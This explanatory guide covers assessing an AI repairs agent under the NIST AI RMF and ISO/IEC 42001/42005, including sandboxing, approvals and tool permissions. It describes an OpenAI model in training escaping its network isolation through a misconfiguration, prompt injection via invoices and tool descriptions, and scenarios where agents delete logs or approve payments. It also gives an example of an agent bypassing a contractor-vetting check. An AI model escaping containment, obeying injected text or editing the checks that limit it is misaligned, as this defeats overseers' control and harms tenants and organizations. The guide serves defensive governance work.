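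### One assessment, step by step

If the housing association assesses its repairs agent with the NIST framework, it can use the table to see which parts of ISO/IEC 42001 that work supports. The table gives the counterparts that the two crosswalks list for each step. The entries in the last column apply to whole categories because INCITS/AI did not map subcategories.

| Step | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
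|---|---|---|
| Context and intended use (MAP 1.1) | 6.1.4; B.5.2 to B.5.5 | 6.2, 6.3.3 to 6.3.5, 6.6.1, 6.6.2, 6.7 |
| Categorization (MAP 2) | B.4.2 to B.4.6, B.6.1.3, B.6.2.3, B.6.2.4, B.6.2.7, B.7.2 to B.7.6, B.8.2, B.9.3 | 5.5, 6.2, 6.3.1, 6.3.2, 6.4, 6.5 |
| Third-party components (MAP 4) | 4.1; B.2.2, B.6.2.7, B.8.2, B.9.2, B.9.4, B.10.3 | Blank |
| Likelihood and magnitude of impacts (MAP 5.1) | 6.1.2; B.5.2 | 6.8.1 to 6.8.3 |
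| Security (MEASURE 2.7) | B.2.3, B.3.2, B.5.2, B.6.1.2, B.6.2.3, B.7.2, B.9.3 | 5.8, 6.8 |
| Privacy (MEASURE 2.10) | B.2.3, B.5.2, B.7.2, B.7.3 | 5.8, 6.8 |
| Decision whether to proceed (MANAGE 1.1) | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.4, B.9.2 to B.9.4 | Blank |
| Priorities and treatment (MANAGE 1.2, 1.3) | 6.1.1 to 6.1.4, 9.3.3 | Blank |
| Residual risk (MANAGE 1.4) | B.5.3, B.5.4, B.6.2.7, B.8.2 | Blank |
| Tracking risks over time (MEASURE 3.1) | 4.4, 8.2, 8.4 | 5.9, 5.12 |
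| Monitoring after deployment (MANAGE 4.1) | 9.2.1; B.6.2.6, B.8.3, B.10.4 | Blank |

**Context.** MAP 1.1 covers the system's purposes, users, setting and applicable laws, along with its possible good and bad effects on people, society and the planet. It is the closest match to Clause 6.1.4, but the clause also requires the assessment to cover foreseeable misuse, which none of the framework's 72 subcategories mentions by name. A housing association could therefore complete MAP 1.1 without considering a housing officer who uses the agent to look for signs of subletting. MAP 1.1 also includes testing and system metrics, which Clause 6.1.4 does not.

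**Categorization** in MAP 2 means defining what the system does and how, not assigning a risk rating. The examples in MAP 2.1 are classifiers, generative models and recommenders. A repairs agent with a purchasing account and a chatbot that only answers tenants' questions could both be recorded as "generative model". The ISO counterparts do not fix this, so the association should add the agent's tools and permissions to its entry.

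**Third-party components.** MAP 4.1 concerns the legal risks of components, including other companies' data and software, and MAP 4.2 concerns the internal controls on them. For the repairs agent, the vendor's model is clearly a component. The contractors' booking platform is less clearly one, because the association would have it even without AI. But the agent acts through the platform, so it is safer to include it.

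**Likelihood and magnitude.** Microsoft maps MAP 5.1 to the risk assessment in Clause 6.1.2 rather than to Clause 6.1.4, which fits how ISO/IEC 42001 divides the work. Clause 6.1.2 requires a "realistic likelihood", where applicable, but does not suggest sources for it. MAP 5.1 lists several: expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports and feedback from outside the team. The association could ask other landlords how often their agents have closed a genuine request as a duplicate.

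**Security.** Under MEASURE 2.7, the organization evaluates the system's security and resilience and documents the result. The ISO passages that Microsoft lists in this row cover policies, roles, objectives, design documents, development data and the impact assessment process. The row should also include B.6.2.4, on verification and validation, and B.6.2.6, which contains the guidance on AI-specific threats. Without them, an organization that followed the row literally could collect policies and never test whether a hidden instruction in a contractor's invoice changes what the agent does.

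**Privacy.** The row for MEASURE 2.10 has a similar weakness. It points to guidance on the data used to develop an AI system and how the organization acquired it, but the association did not train the model. The association's main privacy problem is the mailbox that the agent reads every day. The row omits B.5.4, which lists privacy among the impacts on individuals and would be a better match.

Under MANAGE 1.1, the organization determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should go ahead. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equally direct requirement. Microsoft's row for MANAGE 1.1 omits B.6.2.5, the guidance for control A.6.2.5, which is the only control that refers to "prior to deployment". The row lists B.6.2.4 twice, and the second entry may be a typing error for B.6.2.5. A dated MANAGE 1.1 decision would still be good evidence for the deployment plan that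 A.6.2.5 requires.

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 match well on risk treatment. Under MANAGE 1.2, an organization ranks risks by impact, likelihood and available resources or methods, and under MANAGE 1.3 it plans responses, such as mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk. A finished NIST treatment plan would still need a statement of applicability and management approval, which clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

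**Residual risk.** MANAGE 1.4 concerns documenting the remaining risks to end users and to organizations that acquire the system. Clause 6.1.3, which Microsoft's row does not list, requires designated managers to accept the residual risk. Telling tenants about the risks and having a manager accept them are therefore separate duties. MANAGE 1.4 also does not clearly cover a downstairs neighbour whose ceiling falls in because the agent ignored a leak, since the neighbour neither acquires nor uses the system. The impact assessment should still cover harm to that neighbour.

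**Monitoring.** The plan in MANAGE 4.1 includes user feedback, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, decommissioning and change management. Appeal is useful for the association because tenants need a way to reopen requests the agent has closed. MANAGE 2.4 adds mechanisms and responsibilities for disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. These have no obvious place under the main headings of the ISO/IEC 42005 record, so they are worth copying into the assessment form.

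### What the blanks mean for an agent that uses outside tools

INCITS/AI found no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42005 for eight of the 19 NIST categories: GOVERN 3 (workforce diversity and inclusion), GOVERN 6 (third-party risks), MAP 4 (third-party components), MEASURE 1 (choice of methods and metrics) and all four MANAGE categories.

For the repairs agent, three of these gaps are practical problems. The first is supplier risk, because the agent depends on a model vendor, a mail provider and a booking platform that the association does not control. If the booking platform becomes slow to confirm requests, the agent might treat the delay as a failure and book three plumbers for the same repair. An impact assessment can describe that harm, but it does not settle who must warn the association about changes to the platform or who pays for the extra plumbers.

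The association can take this part from the supplier and responsibility controls in A.10 of ISO/IEC 42001. It could also use GOVERN 6, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3 from the NIST framework. GOVERN 6.2 is especially relevant because it covers contingency processes for failures in third-party data or high-risk AI systems. Organizations can exclude the A.10 controls, so an association that relies on them should check that its statement of applicability includes them.

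Clause 6.1.2 requires risk assessments that can produce comparable results, but it leaves another gap by not naming any metrics. Results are hard to compare without a fixed measure. "Wrong bookings", for example, could mean the wrong trade, the wrong flat or the wrong day, and an agent might do well on one and badly on another. MEASURE 1.1 helps somewhat more by having the organization choose metrics for the most significant risks first and document the risks it cannot or will not measure. A missed gas report may be too rare to appear in a short trial, and the organization should record that instead of a reassuring zero.

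The third gap is risk treatment. An association that followed only ISO/IEC 42005 might describe the gas risk well but have no process for choosing a response, getting it approved and checking that it works. Clause 6.1.3 and the Manage function both include one. Organizations that conform to ISO/IEC 42001 already have to follow Clause 6.1.3, so this gap mainly affects those that use ISO/IEC 42005 alone.

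The blanks in the crosswalk may overstate the gaps. The published ISO/IEC 42005 has headings for measures to address harms and benefits (6.9) and for thresholds (5.7), and the crosswalk includes neither. Clause 6.9 looks at least partly relevant to the Manage function, though recording measures falls short of having a procedure to select and approve them.

The way ISO divides subjects among its standards explains much of the pattern. NIST also hosts a crosswalk by INCITS/AI to ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance standard on AI risk management. It matches Manage with clauses on selecting treatment options and preparing and implementing treatment plans. ISO therefore covers treatment guidance in ISO/IEC 23894, and notes in Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 refer to that standard for help with risk management.

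### Errors in the crosswalk and the limits of any mapping

The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk has several slips. At GOVERN 3.2 it lists "B.3.2 Management review inputs", but that title belongs to Clause 9.3.2, and B.3.2 is about AI roles and responsibilities. At MAP 1.4 it gives the title "Customers" to B.2.2, which is about the AI policy; customers are covered in B.10.4. At MAP 1.5 it titles Clause 6.1.1 "Objective", but the Bureau of Indian Standards edition titles it "General". It lists GOVERN 5.2 twice, with different ISO counterparts each time.

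The crosswalk uses the right titles for the same clauses in other rows, so differences between the draft and the final standard do not explain these errors. Most are easy to correct, but the first is harder because it is unclear whether Microsoft meant the number or the title. Microsoft probably meant B.3.2, since GOVERN 3.2 concerns responsibilities for human oversight.

NIST staff review submitted crosswalks before listing them, but the published conditions only require a crosswalk to reflect the NIST framework accurately, with no similar condition for the other document. NIST also warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

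Even a crosswalk without errors would show only that two passages concern related subjects, not that meeting one is enough to meet the other. GOVERN 1.7, for example, is about safely decommissioning AI systems, but its only listed counterpart is guidance on operation and monitoring. An association could follow that guidance without deciding who will close the agent's mail account when the agent is retired.

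Mappings also depend on the judgment of whoever makes them. The ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk lists no NIST counterpart for that standard's clause on communication and consultation. Another committee could reasonably have linked the clause to GOVERN 5, which is about engagement with relevant AI actors, and to MEASURE 1.3, which includes consulting affected communities.

A crosswalk works best as an index. The association can use it to find the ISO clause that a piece of NIST work might support, then read the clause and check whether the existing record meets it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor will want evidence for the clause, which a completed crosswalk does not provide.

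### Certification, obligation and level of detail

Organizations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST has no certification scheme for its framework. A vendor that advertises an agent as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" has usually made that judgment itself, so a buyer should ask for the documents that support it.

Both texts are voluntary unless a law, customer or contract requires them. An organization that claims conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 must meet Clauses 4 to 10, whereas one that uses the NIST framework can pick the outcomes it finds useful, and NIST expects organizations to apply the framework "in varying degrees and capacities". The association could therefore use the NIST framework for a single agent next week, but to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 it would first need policies, roles, audits and management reviews.

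The NIST framework is more detailed than ISO/IEC 42001 on measurement. MEASURE 2 alone has 13 subcategories, with separate ones for safety, security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. MEASURE 2.6 includes demonstrating that the system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. ISO/IEC 42001 is more exact about records and authority, such as which results an organization must keep and which decisions need management approval. Neither document sets a passing score for an agent.

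### The 2026 revision of the framework

In December NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment and described it as the successor to the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0. An illustration with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

"SI" stands for super intelligence. By the autumn of 2026, NIST was using the term in places where it had previously written "artificial intelligence", such as its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017). The new name is not a good reason for an organization to conclude that a modest repairs agent falls outside the framework, because the document replaces one written for AI systems in general.

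Some of the NIST framework will probably change for political reasons, because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. GOVERN 3 is the most obvious candidate for revision, since its main subject is workforce diversity. These revisions would not change ISO/IEC 42001. Its Clause 4.1 requires an organization to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and B.5.5 recommends considering effects on the environment. An organization that switches to the new NIST text could therefore lose reminders to do work that its ISO certificate still depends on.

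Both crosswalks use the numbering of version 1.0. If the final version 2.0 renumbers or merges subcategories, a reference to "MAP 4.2" in an old assessment could be misleading. The association should write the framework's version next to each reference. For now, it has little reason to redesign its forms to match the draft.

### Newer documents and the steps they add to

The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), published in July 2024, is the framework's main supplement for current models. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or use. This one suggests actions under the framework's subcategories, so it can add to most steps of an assessment. For an agent, the profile's material on prompt injection is most useful at MEASURE 2.7, and its material on components from other suppliers is most useful at MAP 4.

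NIST's main programme on agents is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched on 17 February 2026. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes work on voluntary guidelines, open protocols, agent identity and security evaluations. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* also invited comments on agent security and announced listening sessions on sector-specific barriers to adoption. The protocol work could help with MAP 4, since protocols determine how an agent connects to outside services. The evaluations, like NIST's earlier agent-hijacking tests, add to MEASURE 2.7. But the initiative is a programme of work, so an organization cannot assess an agent against it.

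The identity work addresses a gap in both frameworks. If the repairs agent logs in with a housing officer's account and orders a boiler, the booking platform's records may show that the officer ordered it. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a proposed project on logs that would trace an action to the agent's own identity and then to the person who delegated the permission. The project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, a protocol for granting software limited access to an account. The identity work adds to the system description in MAP 2, the component controls in MAP 4.2 and the monitoring in MEASURE 2.4. NIST was still developing its thinking in October, when Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on the subject.

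The most relevant new document for security measurement is a draft taxonomy of attacks, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November for comment until 18 December. It focuses on attacks against agentic systems and how to mitigate them, and includes a separate index of these attacks. For MEASURE 2.7, the draft could give the association a much better list of threats than the one in ISO/IEC 42001. It also supports MAP 5.1 by helping assessors identify harms, although they cannot use it to determine how likely an attack is against a particular agent.

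NIST's Privacy Framework also adds to the privacy measurement in MEASURE 2.10. NIST (2026) finalized version 1.1 on 8 December, designed for use alongside its Cybersecurity Framework. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the update covers privacy risks from AI and automated decisions. An assessment that lists only the data people have provided can easily miss what an agent could infer from it. A tenant who asks in separate emails for a grab rail, a wider door and a lower worktop has not mentioned a disability, but an agent that reads all three could infer one.

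NIST's planned control overlays for securing AI systems would add to the treatment step, under MANAGE 1.3. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular kind of system. The plans include overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. NIST scheduled an update on the overlays for a workshop in January 2026, along with a discussion of its preliminary draft Cyber AI Profile. That profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI and adds to MEASURE 2.7. The overlays could also help fill the gaps in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, because a note to Clause 6.1.3 allows an organization to take additional controls from existing sources. For example, an overlay could supply tested wording for limiting an agent's credentials, which the association would otherwise have to write itself.

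NIST's work on incident response is at an earlier stage. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. The report identifies areas for future work, including evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users. These topics add to MANAGE 4, but the report records participants' views and does not yet give deployers a procedure. Until NIST provides one, the association has to agree with its vendor in advance who keeps the logs and who tells the tenants.

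UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has published a profile for agentic AI that follows the four NIST functions, so an organization can use it at every step without learning a new structure. The center's 2023 taxonomy of trustworthiness, which NIST includes in its list of crosswalks, connects the properties of a trustworthy system to stages of its life cycle and can help an organization choose what to measure under MEASURE 2. Neither document is official NIST guidance.

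Regulators may be more influential in some sectors. In November the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. OCC (2026) includes an illustrative method for sorting AI systems and agents into risk tiers, along with components on human control, vendors and testing. It is a supervisory document, not a profile of the NIST framework, but its tiers are useful for MAP 2, where an agent that drafts letters and one that moves money can otherwise be placed in the same category.

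## Examining the execution environment

An assessor can learn a lot about an agent from its settings before testing it. If the repairs agent's account has no permission to pay invoices, the agent cannot pay one through that account, whatever text the model produces. Inspecting the settings can therefore rule out an action, which tests cannot do because they only sample behaviour. This holds only if the settings the assessor saw are the ones in force and the agent has no other route to the same action.

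The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its "autonomy", how far it decides its own steps. An assessor can read most of the action-space from the settings. Autonomy is harder to judge because it depends partly on instructions in ordinary language, which a model may interpret in more than one way.

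Singapore launched the framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the current version dates from May. The other main official text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

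The cyber agencies are stricter, recommending that organizations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out letting the repairs agent decide what to do about a gas smell. IMDA accepts agents in more sensitive work, such as recruitment, if people approve the important decisions. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an organization to follow either text.

### The environment record

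ISO/IEC 42001 does not explicitly require an environment record. The last column of the table shows which controls and guidance each entry supports. Some of these links are inferences, especially those for identity and permissions, which the standard's lists of resources omit.

| Item | Example entry for the repairs agent | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The vendor's cloud, on a virtual machine for this customer only | A.4.5, B.6.2.7 |
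| Isolation | No connection to the rent ledger or tenancy files | A.4.5 |
| Network access | The mail server and booking platform; no open web | A.4.5 |
| Identity | Its own account; the repairs manager is accountable for it | A.4.2, A.6.2.8 |
| Permissions | Read and send repairs email, close reports, book visits, place orders | A.4.2 |
| Connected tools | Mail connector 3.2, from the mail provider; booking connector 1.8, from the platform | A.4.4, A.10.3 |
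| Spending and rate limits | £500 an order, £2,000 a day, four orders an hour; the booking platform enforces all three | B.6.2.7 |
| Approvals | A housing officer approves the closing of any report | B.9.3 |
| How to stop it | The duty manager disables the account; staff take over the mailbox | B.6.2.7 |
| Logs | Every tool call, its inputs, its result and any approver | A.6.2.8 |

Controls A.4.2, A.4.4 and A.4.5 cover the system's resources. According to the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, third parties can provide these resources. The vendor's cloud therefore belongs in the record even though the association does not own it. The ISO/IEC 42005 heading "deployment environment complexity and constraints" suits the whole record. It appears as clause 6.6.2 in the contents list of the ISO/IEC draft and again in the example template.

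B.6.2.7 suggests documenting technical assumptions about the run-time environment, related software and data. These assumptions are worth comparing with the actual setup, because a vendor may have designed its agent for a mailbox that only employees can write to. If the association connects it to the public repairs address, the agent may work as documented but in conditions the vendor never considered.

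The assessor should also note the source of each entry. A permission list seen in the administrator's console is good evidence, the project manager's recollection of it is weaker, and a sales brochure is weaker still. Some entries will depend on the vendor, and IMDA recommends asking vendors for features such as narrowly scoped access keys and logs of tool calls. General statements about governance are a poor substitute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes the company's approach to risk as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001, but it does not show what an agent can do in a buyer's systems.

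The agent's identity needs particular care because an agent that logs in as a housing officer can do everything the officer can, including tasks that have nothing to do with repairs. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, and regularly comparing the list of approved agents with those running. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

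A £500 spending limit set in the booking platform is stronger than one written in the agent's instructions, because it works even if the model ignores those instructions. IMDA prefers limits enforced outside the model and gives the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets the maximum bank transfer and the employee records the agent may use. Separate hardware then blocks anything outside those terms.

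### Isolation and stopping

Isolation limits how far a mistake can spread. An agent on its own virtual machine, with access to two services, can damage those services and whatever depends on them. The same agent on an officer's laptop could affect everything the laptop can reach.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's containment measures. The details here come from a Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). Sandboxes limit the files, tools and network resources that a model can use. Virtual machines separate workloads from one another, and OpenAI has cut its training clusters off from the outside internet.

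These measures can still fail. In September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access because of a configuration error in a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into network addresses. Monitoring detected the problem, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company acknowledges that even several layers of isolation may not hold against more capable models. It now uses its own strongest models to look for weaknesses and monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

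A housing association does not need defences on this scale for a repairs agent, but it can make the same kind of configuration error and will have fewer people looking for it. The design may specify no internet access while a setting allows it. An assessor should base the network entry on the current settings and have a technician confirm that a forbidden connection fails.

OpenAI also has a central system that, according to its *Control Room*, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and stops output if the system itself goes down. The repairs agent should likewise stop placing orders if the approval service or the spending check breaks, until someone fixes it. *Control Room* covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, so a customer should not count on this system to stop a purchased agent.

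A fast stop helps only once someone has noticed the problem. Suppose the agent starts placing needless £500 orders at 5 p.m. on a Friday, and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday. At four orders an hour for 64 hours, it could place 256 orders worth £128,000. The daily limit of £2,000 would cap this at £8,000 across the four calendar days, whereas taking another 35 seconds to stop the agent would make almost no difference.

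The entry on stopping the agent should also cover what to do afterwards, because neither disabling the account nor restoring an earlier version of the agent cancels orders already waiting in the booking platform. Someone has to use the log to list the visits to cancel and the tenants to phone. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

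Stopping the agent can cause harm too. If nobody reads the repairs mailbox that evening, a report of a burst pipe goes unanswered. IMDA warns that staff can lose the ability to do a job by hand once agents have taken it over, so the association should name the people who will replace the agent and make sure they can still do the work.

### Classing the agent's actions

The assessor should list every action that the permissions in the record allow, even those the project team has no plans to use. For each action, the assessor can then ask whether anyone can undo it, who it affects, and whether a person approves it first.

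This method combines advice from both official texts. ASD's ACSC recommends classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. IMDA lists reversibility and the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that affect risk, and recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. The method also asks who is affected, which aligns it more closely with Clause 6.1.4 on people and societies. Assessors can leave likelihood to the risk assessment, because the settings contain little evidence of it.

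The table shows a first draft of the repairs agent's actions, before the association had decided on the approvals in its final record.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who is affected | Approval in the draft | Decision before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an email "plumbing" | Yes | Repairs staff | None | Allow |
| Book a visit | Until the contractor sets out | Tenant, contractor | None | Allow, with a reminder the tenant can answer |
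| Place an order | Sometimes, for a fee | Association, contractor | None | Allow within the limits |
| Email a tenant | No | Tenant | None | Allow fixed templates only |
| Close a report | Yes, but not the delay | Tenant, neighbours | None | Require approval |
| Delete an email | Perhaps not | Tenant with a legal claim | None | Remove the permission |

The association should not deploy the tool with permission to take an action that nobody can undo, that affects someone outside the organization and that needs no approval. It can remove the permission, narrow it or require approval. Removal is best when the task does not need the action, as with deleting emails, because the tool can still do the task and the safeguard does not depend on anyone paying attention.

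It is easy to overstate how reversible an action is, because restoring a record may not undo the effects of changing it. An officer can reopen a closed report with one click, but the tenant may already have spent four days without heating. IMDA makes a similar point about changes that create further obligations, such as entering into a contract. The assessor should record how long an action can be reversed and which effects would remain after reversal.

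Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. According to IMDA, the company scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. About 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these once the requester confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

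The tiers are sensible overall, but Dayos treats every action in the lowest tier as reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. If the company withdraws access two weeks later, the person still knows what they have read. The confirmation is also a weak check here, since it comes from the person who wanted the access.

### Why permissions need assessing together

A table that lists each action separately can make an agent look safer than it is. Two permissions that are harmless on their own can together allow a harmful action, because the agent may be able to use one to change something that the other's limits depend on.

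Suppose the association gives the repairs agent two tools. The first updates the list of approved contractors, so that staff no longer have to correct telephone numbers by hand, and can also add new entries. The second places orders of up to £500, but only with contractors on the list. On its own, the first tool can't send anyone to a tenant's home, and the second can send only firms that the association has checked.

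On a Sunday, a tenant reports a broken boiler, and no listed contractor is free. The mailbox contains an advertisement from a heating firm that promises same-day visits. The agent adds the firm to the list and places an order for £180, although nobody has checked the firm and the flat is occupied. Both calls are within the agent's permissions, the price is well under the limit, and nobody has attacked the system.

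The ordering tool was safe only because someone else controlled the list of approved contractors. Once the agent can edit that list, the "approved contractors only" rule no longer restricts it. A lower spending limit would not help, because the harm does not depend on the price. The association could restore the check by limiting the first tool to correcting existing telephone numbers, or by having a person approve new entries.

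Checking every combination of permissions quickly becomes impractical. Five permissions form 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more, while ten form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations. The assessor can reasonably start with pairs, asking whether one permission lets the agent change a list, limit, record or approval that makes the other safe. For longer chains, the assessor will need to judge which are plausible. Pairs in which one tool reads information and the other sends it out belong with the examination of reachable data.

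The record should cover who can give the agent instructions as well as what the agent can do. ASD's ACSC describes an agent given broad write access so that it can install security updates. An insider without administrator rights asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged agent to act for them.

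Splitting the work between two agents helps only if the second checks what it receives. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust it. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gains the agent's access and can approve payments, and the logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted identity. The organization had reviewed the agent's permissions only once, at launch.

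### Human approval as a safeguard

Approval works only if the software makes the agent wait for it. A prompt instruction to ask first can fail, and IMDA recommends enforcing approval through the system where possible. ASD's ACSC adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If no approver is available, the safe default is to refuse the action.

The approver also needs enough information to disagree. The prompt "Close report 4471 as a duplicate?" gives a housing officer little chance of catching a mistake. Showing both emails side by side would reveal that the first was about a dripping tap and the second mentions gas. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, explains complicated commands and any side effects in plain language before asking for approval. This helps, but if a model writes the explanation, it can contain the same misunderstanding as the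 action, so the officer should still see the original emails.

Reviewers also need training, which B.9.3 recommends along with the authority to override the agent. A new receptionist may be allowed to press "reject" but not know which symptoms suggest a carbon monoxide leak.

Approval by habit is harder to assess before launch. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has been reliable. A person who has approved 200 correct bookings has little reason to read the next one closely. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists a related problem, "technology complacency", as a possible source of risk with mature technology. Neither text gives a measured rate at which people approve agents' requests without reading them, so an assessor should not assume that approval will catch any particular share of errors.

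IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Both measures are useful but ambiguous. Suppose an officer receives 300 requests in a month and correctly rejects three. The officer caught every mistake if the agent made three, but missed 12 if it made 15. A second person can find out which by rechecking a sample of the approved requests. Response times can be more revealing, because an officer who takes two seconds to approve a request that involves reading two emails can't have read them carefully.

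The association can control the number of requests. If the agent handles 120 emails a day and asks for approval three times per email, the officer faces 360 requests. At a minute each, that is six hours of work, and the officer will soon start to hurry. Classifying the actions first might leave ten requests that matter. Singapore's government technology agency took a similar approach by letting users run coding agents in sandboxes where some commands no longer need approval every time.

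The record should also state how long an approval lasts. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while approval of a command can be permanent for a project. The system can still prompt for approval again if a later command looks riskier than the approved one. Without that check, a person who approved one harmless use may have unknowingly approved many later uses.

### Connected tools that change after approval

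An agent can change even if no one at the association modifies it, because its tools often belong to other companies. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic developed. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent and describes each one to help the model choose between them. If the server runs on its owner's computers, the owner can add a tool, rewrite a description or change what a tool does without the association installing anything.

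ASD's ACSC warns that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that tools can send instructions back to the model. If a connector's description changes to "the fastest way to resolve any repair", the agent might send it jobs that should go to the emergency line. The agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions, with regular checks. IMDA similarly recommends that agents connect only to trusted MCP servers.

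The version number is important because an allow list that names only the server also permits any later version its owner publishes. If the owner offers no fixed versions, the association can save a copy of the tool names, inputs and descriptions on the day of approval and regularly compare it with the live server. This will not reveal a change in what a tool does if those details stay the same, so the supplier should also agree to give notice of changes. Such an agreement would support control A.10.3, whose guidance recommends deciding how closely to monitor each supplier according to the risk.

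Permissions can go out of date as well. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, a customer-support agent checks its permissions when it starts and relies on that result from then on. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent can still use sensitive account functions that should require a new check each time. The record should state whether the system checks permissions at every call or only once.

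Singapore's government technology agency added connections in stages. It first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems, and allowed no MCP servers. Approved servers come in the second phase, starting with one for the design tool Figma. A smaller organization could similarly launch the repairs agent with only the mail connector and add bookings a month later.

IMDA suggests sorting changes by risk, which can help an organization decide which ones are significant under Clause 8.4. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, get a light review. Model updates and changes to autonomy may need a full governance review, and critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

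These categories are a good starting point, but sorting changes by their effect on the environment record is safer than relying on type alone. If the only rule that sends gas reports to a person is in the prompt, a small edit to the prompt could remove the most important safeguard. A corrected spelling in a tool description needs only a note. A new version with the same functions needs a review of the permission pairs and some repeat tests. A new action for the agent, a higher limit, a removed approval or a different model should trigger reassessment before the change goes live.

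Blocking unknown versions by default gives the association time to assess a release before the agent uses it. If the booking platform releases version 1.9 overnight, the agent cannot use it until someone at the association approves it. Until then, the release is still a proposed change for the association, which fits the wording of Clause 8.4.

### Behaviour within the permissions

Inspection cannot show how the model will behave within its permissions. The environment record can show that the repairs agent is able to book either a gas engineer or a plumber, but not which one it will choose when a tenant writes that the kitchen "smells funny again".

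Even a perfect record of the agent's account, tools and limits would not show what it will do with the tenant's email, because the same email can lead to different actions on different runs. One run might ask the tenant a sensible question, while another books a drain inspection. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organizations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. An assessor can check from the settings whether the association has followed that advice, but needs to run the agent to see how it handles the email.

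## Examining the data the tool can reach

The settings that show what an agent can do also show what it can read. With most software, a designer decides in advance which records the program will use. A payroll program, for example, reads the salary table because someone wrote that step. An agent chooses what to read as it works, so nobody can list the data it will use until the task is over. Before deployment, an assessor can list only the data the agent can reach.

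The data controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are mostly written for data that a system uses. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, most of the A.7 controls share the narrow wording of A.4.3. A.7.2 covers data for developing a system, A.7.3 and A.7.5 cover data "used in" it, and A.7.4 covers data "used to develop and operate" it. These controls suit a team that picks a data set, cleans it and trains a model on it, but they poorly fit the repairs agent, which uses only a few of the 50,000 emails it can open.

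The standard does not mention reachable data, but a duty to examine data the agent has not yet opened can be inferred from Clause 6.1.4, which covers the potential consequences of deployment and foreseeable misuse. An email the agent has never opened can still cause harm, because a badly worded search or a hidden instruction could bring it into the model's context on the next run. If a list of everything the account can open would be too long to write, that is a good reason to cut the account's access before launch.

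### The data inventory

The assessor should build the inventory by signing in with the agent's account and checking what it can open, because project documents describe only the access that someone meant to give. Suppose an administrator at the housing association added the agent's account to the "Property Services" group so that it could open the repairs mailbox. Membership would also let the agent open the complaints mailbox, which nobody had discussed.

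| Field | Repairs mailbox | Complaints mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Emails from tenants, contractors and staff since 2019 | Emails and scanned letters since 2016 |
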